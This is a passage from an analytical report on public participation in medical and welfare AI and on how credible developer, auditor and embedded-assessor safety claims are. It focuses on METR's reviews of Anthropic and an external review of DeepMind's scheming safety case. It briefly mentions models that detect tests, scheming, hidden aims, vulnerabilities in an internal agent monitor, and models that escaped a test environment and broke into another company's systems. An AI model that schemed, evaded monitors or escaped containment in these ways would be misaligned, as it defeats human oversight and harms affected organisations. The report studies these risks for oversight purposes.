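| Degree | What people do | What they need to know about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Learn about the system | The main doubt, and what they can do about it |
| Consulting | Offer facts or opinions while others decide | What the safety claim assumes about them and their surroundings |
| Collaborating | Help to design options, tests or limits | Each open doubt, how much it matters and what resolving it would cost |
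| Deciding | Settle whether and how people will use the system | All of this, plus disagreements among experts, the standard of proof and the cost of waiting |

A developer who asks former patients "Are you comfortable with AI helping your doctor?" will get opinions about AI in general. If the developer explains that the system doesn't measure coughing, some patients may remember being too weak to cough, or too sedated to tell anyone.

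Delgado and colleagues applied their scale to 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by advising on the threshold it uses to classify cases. Patients are as entitled as engineers to a view on that threshold, because it sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. No project let participants rule out using AI. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and fewer than a quarter of the projects met the same participants more than once.

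Giving participants more power is not always better, and Delgado and colleagues don't claim that it is. A hospital can consult nurses about how they use an alert without handing over the decision to them. But it would be misleading to describe that consultation as patients and staff approving the system.

### Mapping a Dutch welfare system

Some governments publish algorithm registers, online lists of the software they use in public services. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues worked with a Dutch city to test how well people could understand one system from its entry in the city's register (*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, 2026). The system, Avola, helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. It applies rules that people wrote from the law, so it should be easier to explain than a neural network.

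Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, which mediates disputes between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations. Six attended three-hour mapping workshops, where they received a large printed map of Avola and the bodies around it, drawn mainly from the register, and a worksheet with 11 questions. Each person spent 40 minutes correcting the map alone, then they compared notes and continued.

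The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but the entries read only "Yes". The participants couldn't tell who had carried out the assessments, when, for which version of the software, or with what results. They also couldn't tell how the city handled complaints. The entry emphasised that a caseworker always has the final say, but one participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that it didn't describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide.

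De Troya and colleagues combined the maps and analysed the result using a method from industrial safety. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what and who gets feedback, look for actions that could cause a loss, and describe how that might happen. In one chain of scenarios, Avola uses out-of-date personal data, a possibility that someone from the ombudsman's office had raised. The caseworker trusts the software because it "implements the law", and wrongly refuses the benefit. The citizen complains, but the city may treat the complaint as a single case and never notice a pattern. The ombudsman then asks how anyone tested Avola and learns only that there were "legal tests".

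The city let the researchers read the fundamental-rights assessment, which included a question about how the city measured Avola's errors. The city had answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. It could not know that errors were marginal without some idea of how many there were. Municipal staff had explained that the aldermen, the local politicians who approve such systems, rely on these assessments, so the aldermen would have been deciding without an error rate.

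De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the register alone. That is convincing, but they also had interviews and internal documents, and a safety engineer with the same documents might have found many of the same problems. It is therefore hard to know how much the participants added. The scenarios describe what could happen, and the study does not show that Avola has wrongly refused anyone.

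No caseworkers took part, nor did anyone who had applied for benefits. The people from the ombudsman's office, who deal with citizens' complaints, added the least to the map. They found the thinking behind it foreign to their work, and one noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. An applicant might have reported, for instance, that caseworkers never mention Avola. A project that lets affected people contribute only by annotating an engineer's diagram may miss much of what they know.

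### What a British panel asked for

In March and April 2026 the Health Foundation, a British charity, and the polling company Ipsos held three workshops on how to regulate medical AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reports 75 participants, while Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* gives 78. The participants met partly online and partly in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. They heard from experts, examined real uses of AI, and weighed accuracy against speed and fairness.

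*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes public support for medical AI as conditional on safeguards. Participants put accuracy first. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, and to have shown this over enough time in a real setting. They also wanted human oversight, particularly for diagnosis, and continuous monitoring after release, with regulators able to step in if problems appeared. They valued speed as a way to shorten waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured.

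The summaries by Ipsos and the Commission describe the format of the workshops but not how the experts presented uncertainty, such as whether they gave a range for error rates. This affects how to interpret the result, because people who ask for accuracy after seeing that a tool misses one cancer in ten are objecting to a known failure rate, while those who have seen no figures may just be expressing a sensible dislike of mistakes.

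The panel's standard also leaves a decision open. Suppose a system judges 231 cases, clinicians judge another 231, and both are right 87% of the time. The margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 231) ≈ 0.06

or about six percentage points. The system could be as good as the clinicians, or noticeably worse. A regulator who wants to apply the panel's standard has to decide how large a shortfall it is willing to risk missing, and a future panel could help with that if someone showed it this calculation.

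The Commission also wanted to hear from people whom ordinary panels may overlook. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, ran workshops for *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Participants discussed the examples of software that takes notes for a doctor, a system for triage and booking, and a diagnostic tool, rather than abstract probabilities. They judged whether a use was acceptable by what would happen if it went wrong, whether anyone could spot and correct the mistake, and who would suffer. They asked for plain language, evidence that AI improves care, and the option of talking to a person. Carers wanted clear benchmarks and a way to stop a system that was doing harm.

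An Irish citizens' jury made some similar requests. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 jurors met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. They wanted a regulator for medical AI with powers set out in law. According to IrishHealthPro, they also wanted a national campaign to explain where the health service uses AI and what part it plays in care.

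The jury's voting rule shows how a panel's recommendations can hide its members' doubts. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, jurors rated each proposal "Love it", "Like it", "Live with it", "Lament it" or "Loathe it". A proposal passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. With all 24 voting, a recommendation could pass even if four jurors loathed it and the other 20 chose only "Live with it". The list would be more useful to a government if it showed how jurors voted on each recommendation.

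### Unpaid work

Participation takes effort, and the people who make that effort often get little in return. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) use "epistemic burden" to mean the work of gathering enough information to reason, ask questions, act or decide. The burden can be heavy. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* describes how researchers evaluated an Australian citizens' jury on medical AI. The jury ran for 15 days online and three in Sydney (*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*), a schedule that few people caring for a sick relative could manage.

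The company may sell a better product because of what participants told it. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" and "you participate" but ending with "they profit".

Paying people helps, and participants in the National Voices workshops received a fee, but a fee doesn't give carers the time to attend. Organisers can reduce the burden more by asking people about things they already know. A nurse needs no training in statistics to describe how ward staff respond to an alert, and the developer can come to the ward to ask. Participants have more work to do as they take on more of the decision, which is a good reason not to ask everyone to decide everything. De Troya and colleagues would give more of the work to ombudsmen, journalists and civil society organisations, who already have some of the expertise.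 They can examine a risk assessment on citizens' behalf, but only people who have been refused a benefit can report what that was like.

### Consultation without influence

A developer can hold a workshop with affected people and change nothing as a result. Birhane and colleagues cite Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that participation without a transfer of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and lets those in charge claim that they considered every side.

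A true report is useful for safety whether or not the person who makes it has any power. If a nurse explains that doctors skip the morning examination, a safety claim that depends on that examination is doubtful even if the nurse has no vote. But people will stop making reports if they see no response to them. A developer can guard against this by publishing each concern with its response, including the reasons for doing nothing. Until then, "We consulted patients" is poor evidence that a system is safe, because it would be equally true if the patients had warned against the system.

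Giving participants the final decision raises the separate problem of why others should accept it. Birhane and colleagues argue that exercises convened by private bodies can't replace democratic politics, in which decision-makers answer to citizens. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to influence how fast the most capable systems develop. Independence would protect the assembly from pressure, but someone would still have to explain why companies and voters should accept its verdict. A hospital panel has an easier task because the hospital can agree in advance to follow its decision.

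### Who is in the room

People who volunteer for a workshop on AI are rarely typical. The answer can also depend on who is consulted. In the Commission's call for evidence, 77% of patients and members of the public considered the current rules for medical AI too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents considered them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive.

Some organisers try to correct for this by selecting participants at random. The Australian jury's organisers sent invitations at random and chose 30 adults to match the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. People can still decline, and Birhane and colleagues note that those with the least time or the weakest literacy are typically missing.

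Even a perfectly random panel is too small to include everyone who matters for safety. Suppose a system works badly for 5% of patients. The chance that a random panel of 24 includes none of them is

0.95^24 ≈ 0.29

If the system fails 2% of patients, the chance rises to about 62%. A developer looking for defeaters should therefore seek out people with unusual conditions or circumstances, even if they don't represent the wider population. A representative panel is better for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because that decision should reflect what the public wants. An organiser who uses one panel for both purposes is likely to do one of them badly.

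Consulting stand-ins instead of the affected people takes fewer resources, but it is risky. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that asked teachers to think like children to design AI for them. Teachers know a lot about children, but children may hide the safety problem from them.

### Technical questions

Many questions about AI safety are beyond most members of the public. Patients cannot judge from experience whether a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Local knowledge also helps little in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The argument for listening to affected people is therefore much stronger for an AI system used in a hospital than for these questions.

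Still, lay people can use technical evidence if someone presents it well. In *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, jurors discussing health innovations referred back to the experts' statistics and reminded one another of the examples. One juror thought that having 2% at high risk and 98% at low risk made the choice obvious on cost grounds. But using a figure is easier than checking it, and whether 2% is small depends on what happens to that 2%.

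Experts also have trouble with badly presented figures. In a 2000 experiment described by the Institute of Medicine, researchers asked doctors to work out how much to trust a screening test for bowel cancer. Only one doctor in 24 answered correctly when the figures were given as percentages, compared with 16 in 24 when they were given as counts of people. Some apparent public ignorance may therefore result from poor presentation.

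Discussions can also drift off topic. In DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026), organisers wanted views on AI trained on sensitive data for research, but participants turned to mainstream AI models, probably because these were in the news. A panel on the extubation system could easily end up discussing chatbots. A good chair can prevent that, but can't make up for one-sided evidence. If the developer picks the experts, jurors may never hear the strongest doubts about the system, and they won't know enough to ask about them. Someone other than the developer should choose the experts, and include at least one who thinks the system isn't ready.

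## Credibility: why a listener should believe the stated confidence

Whoever knows most about an AI system's safety usually profits when others think the system is safe. A developer can report a failure rate with a range and list every gap in its tests, but a hospital considering the system will still wonder whether a developer with worse results would have written the same thing. Legal penalties for false claims help only when someone can detect them. Two results that economists published in the early 1980s explain what a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in what the listener believes.

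### Statements that cost nothing

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker and that the listener can't check. They found that it can be informative if the speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, and becomes less informative as their interests diverge.

Suppose a hospital plans to have nurses re-examine some of the patients whom the extubation system marks as ready. The right number of checks could be anything from 0 to 100 per 100 patients, depending on how reliable the system is, which only the developer knows. The developer wants its product to save labour, so it always prefers 10 fewer checks per 100 patients than the hospital does. Each side is worse off the further the actual number is from the one it prefers.

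The developer can't credibly state the exact number. If the hospital believed every figure, a developer whose system needed 60 checks would say 50. The hospital would learn to add 10, and the developer would then say 40. But the hospital can believe a vaguer message, where the developer says only "few checks", for any number up to 70, or "many checks", for anything higher. The hospital orders 35 checks, the middle of the range, when it hears "few", and 85 when it hears "many". A developer whose system needs 80 checks would like 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it does best by truthfully saying "many".

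As many as five messages can be credible if the two sides differ by only 2 checks, but the hospital learns nothing if they differ by 25 or more. Even when the difference is small, the hospital may learn nothing, because if it expects to learn nothing, it will ignore the developer, who then has no reason to choose its words carefully. A listener also learns nothing from a speaker who wants to persuade them whatever the truth is, which is another reason to reject persuasion as the aim of these conversations.

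Careless drafting may therefore not be the only cause of vague ratings such as "low". If the developer in the example replaced "few checks" with "37 checks", the hospital would learn nothing, because it couldn't believe the number. Precise figures are still worth asking for, because they are easier to check later.

### Evidence that the listener can check

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can show or withhold evidence about their product but can't fake it. Under certain conditions, even sellers with bad news reveal it.

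Suppose four developers have systems that fail in 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of cases. Each has a certified test result, and hospitals pay more for a lower failure rate. Hospitals know the four rates but not which developer has which. If all four developers stayed silent, a hospital would assume the average, 3.75%, for each. The developers with 1% and 2% can therefore charge more if they publish their results. The average for the other two is then 6%, so the developer with 4% publishes as well. Hospitals can then infer that the developer who stays silent has the 8% rate.

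This chain of disclosures can break in several places.

- Hospitals can't check the evidence. A certificate that anyone could forge is cheap talk.
- Hospitals don't know whether the developer has any evidence. Suppose the four rates are equally common but half of all developers never ran the test. Those with results of 1%, 2% or 4% still publish, but the average among the silent is now only about 4.6%. A developer that has measured 8% can hide among those that never looked.
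- Publishing is expensive, for example because it would help competitors or attackers. Silence then has an innocent explanation.
- Listeners don't notice what is missing. A hospital's purchasing team may ask why a brochure contains no failure rate, but a patient reading a leaflet probably won't.
- Listeners disagree about which results are good. A system with few missed cases and many false alarms may suit one ward and not another, so nobody can rank the developers from best to worst.

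Most of these problems affect the most capable AI models. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra also thinks the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, so there may be no equivalent of the certified test result.

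An outside assessor can give a listener some reason to believe a company's stated confidence, because the assessor can check the evidence, find out which tests the company ran, and read trade secrets without publishing them. The listener then has to decide whether to believe the assessor, which depends on the assessor's interests and on how much the company let the assessor see.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

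Anthropic published its August Risk Report on 14 August, according to Constantin. METR published a review on 20 October of the report's misalignment section, which makes graded claims such as "very unlikely". Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had a veto but removed nothing.

According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR's reviewers questioned the methodology of Anthropic's report but agreed with its rating of the risk as low.

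This does support the rating, but someone who reads only a report can judge whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, not whether the evidence is accurate or complete. Readers of Anthropic's February report couldn't have learned from it that the classifiers were switched off on the contractors' platforms, because its writers apparently didn't know.

Close reading can still expose a weak argument. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, which relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. The survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A listener who hears only that METR agreed with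 Anthropic would not learn that METR had different reasons.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's two reviews of the August report cover different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed the verdict.

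Alongside the November review, METR published a deeper but more heavily redacted assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list important evidence it could not discuss.

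The number of redactions in a review is a poor guide to how much a reader should believe it. The October review looks more trustworthy than the November assessment if judged only by their redaction notices, but a review based on one report contains few secrets to remove, while one based on months of internal data may contain many. Knowing whether the redacted material supports the conclusion is more useful, and METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to disclose this.

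The redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgment. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about it. Outsiders might interpret this evidence differently, but they can't examine it.

The October review appeared 67 days after the Risk Report, and the November review appeared 83 days after it. Neither covers Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released later in November.

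### A safety case reviewed from outside

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review done with even less access than METR had in October. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from what the company had published.

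The reviewers wanted to know how much confidence the safety case needed to provide, since a system that could kill people needs stronger evidence of safety than one that could only annoy them. DeepMind had published no analysis of this. The reviewers' own best attempt suggested that the risk was high, partly because the model might be in use across a company responsible for Android, Chrome and Search. They couldn't tell how widely it was used, because the safety case covered "internal deployment" without explaining which teams that included.

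Two of the reviewers checked every step of the argument for defeaters and criticised each other's findings. They found several defeaters that the safety case had not resolved. One of the safety case's premises is that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing an analogy with human employees.

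The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital as a counterexample to that premise. It lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. This counterexample is weaker than the CrowdStrike outage because the loss is well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The remaining doubt may also grow. The safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind is trying to improve some of these abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because they make a product more useful. The reviewers want the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

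Two members also tried to weigh the test evidence formally, by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They valued the discipline of this method but found that the outputs "were not directly useful".

A team in this position can criticise a claim more easily than confirm it. Finding one missing step is enough to show that a published argument fails. To confirm that the system is safe, the reviewers would have needed hazard analyses and other engineering records that DeepMind had not published and may not have. The review therefore supports the statement "this argument does not establish its conclusion", but not "Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous" or "DeepMind has no better evidence".

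### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an audit. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine how the whole company manages risk. Brundage and colleagues want audits of the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

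AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer, such as hiding bad results. Any problems the auditors missed would then be ones the developer hadn't found either.

An audit's assurance level describes how thorough the audit was, but people can easily mistake it for a measure of the system's safety. An AAL-4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a system is dangerous, and a safe system might have had only an AAL-1 audit. If a company advertises "AAL-2" without the auditors' conclusion, listeners can't tell whether the auditors found the system safe.

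Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. They warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. For the extubation system, an audit might expire when the developer retrains the model or the hospital starts using it on children.

### Assessors inside the company

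Another proposal is to let assessors work at the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them the same access as employees who do similar work, including access to live systems, staff and documents. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Assessors would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months, and take serious concerns to the board or another oversight body. The company could redact sensitive material but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

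The main benefit is that assessors can follow up on something unexpected. If they had been at Anthropic in February, they could have sent a test prompt through the contractors' platforms to see whether the classifiers blocked it, although they would still have had to think of doing so.

There have been two small pilots. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved, and that the incident was so large that they left much of the analysis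 to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a longer arrangement, under which it had started giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

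Different checks entitle outsiders to make different claims.

| Check | An honest claim | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | "The published argument has these gaps." | "The company has no better evidence." |
| Reading the company's internal report | "Experts who read the full argument accept its conclusion." | "Experts checked the facts." |
| AAL-1 audit | "Auditors examined this system, relying heavily on what the company told them." | "The company manages its risks well." |
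| AAL-2 audit | "Auditors examined the company as a whole and took less on trust." | "The company could not have deceived them." |
| AAL-4 audit (not yet feasible) | "Auditors ruled out significant deception." | "The system is safe." |
| Embedded assessment | "Assessors with staff-like access investigated these systems between these dates." | "They would have found any serious problem." |

### Who checks the checkers

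In Crawford and Sobel's model, an assessor's interests must be closer to the listener's than the developer's are for the assessor to tell the listener more than the developer can. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. People would generally consider an accountant to have a conflict of interest if the accountant had lived with or dated someone they had to audit.

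METR's published work is some evidence against this. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say publicly that a survey was badly designed, or that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. But in all three reviews described above, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. So its record doesn't show what would happen if it thought the risk was high, or whether Anthropic would let it continue.

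Gyges also suspects that embedding METR is an attempt to evade oversight. The weakness of the arrangement doesn't show this, since a company that sincerely wanted oversight might also start with the assessors already available. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

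Laws have begun to require outside checks. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. If a company can choose its auditor, it may still choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose making this harder through standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

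At the other extreme, Anthropic's August report includes a check with almost no independence. In a short section, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, including Claude models. The review might catch a mistake in the reasoning. But if a model were hiding dangerous aims, its approval would be worthless, so Claude's approval is weak evidence that it isn't hiding any.

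Cotra, who works at METR, proposes that assessors publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge whether the assessors were competent, and a company would gain less from hiring friendly assessors. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret METR's report on the Hugging Face incident about as well as Cotra could. Anthropic's redactions made it much harder for readers to do the same with the assessment METR published six weeks later.

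### How reviewers can state their limits

METR already puts notes about access and redactions at the top of its reviews, before the conclusions. The notes are precise but written for specialists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions except where noted. An expert can use that statement to decide which conclusions need caution, but a lay reader also needs to know what the reviewers did and what they could have missed.

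For the October review, a plain version might be: "Three of us read Anthropic's internal report. We did not check its facts or test its models. Anthropic could have stopped us from publishing this, but it removed nothing." For the extubation system, a reviewer might write: "The manufacturer paid me, and I spent two days reading its test results. I did not run the system or visit a hospital that uses it. I asked for results from a second hospital, but the manufacturer had none."

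Asking the manufacturer for results from a second hospital helps remove one of the doubts that let manufacturers hide bad news. If a review lists only what the reviewer read, a hospital using the review can't tell whether the manufacturer has no results from elsewhere or is withholding bad ones. The reviewer should therefore report what they asked for and whether the manufacturer refused, didn't have it, or supplied it on condition that it stay secret.

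Lay readers would probably struggle to tell a light review from a deep one. METR's October and November reviews appeared 16 days apart under titles that differ only in the name of the section, and both agree that the risk was low. Even readers who know METR's work can't assume that all its reviews are equally deep. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials, more than it gave the reviewers in October.

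Notes about depth may not help much if readers give them as little weight as people gave to caveats in the trust experiments. Researchers could test this by showing one group a light review and another group a deep review with the same verdict, then asking both how likely it is that a serious problem remains. If the answers were the same, the notes would not be affecting readers' estimates.

Until someone runs that experiment, reviewers can at least use a review's title to show how deep the review went, since the title is the part most likely to be repeated in a headline or on a slide. "Comments on Anthropic's report" would suit the October review, and "Investigation at Anthropic" would suit the work behind the November one.
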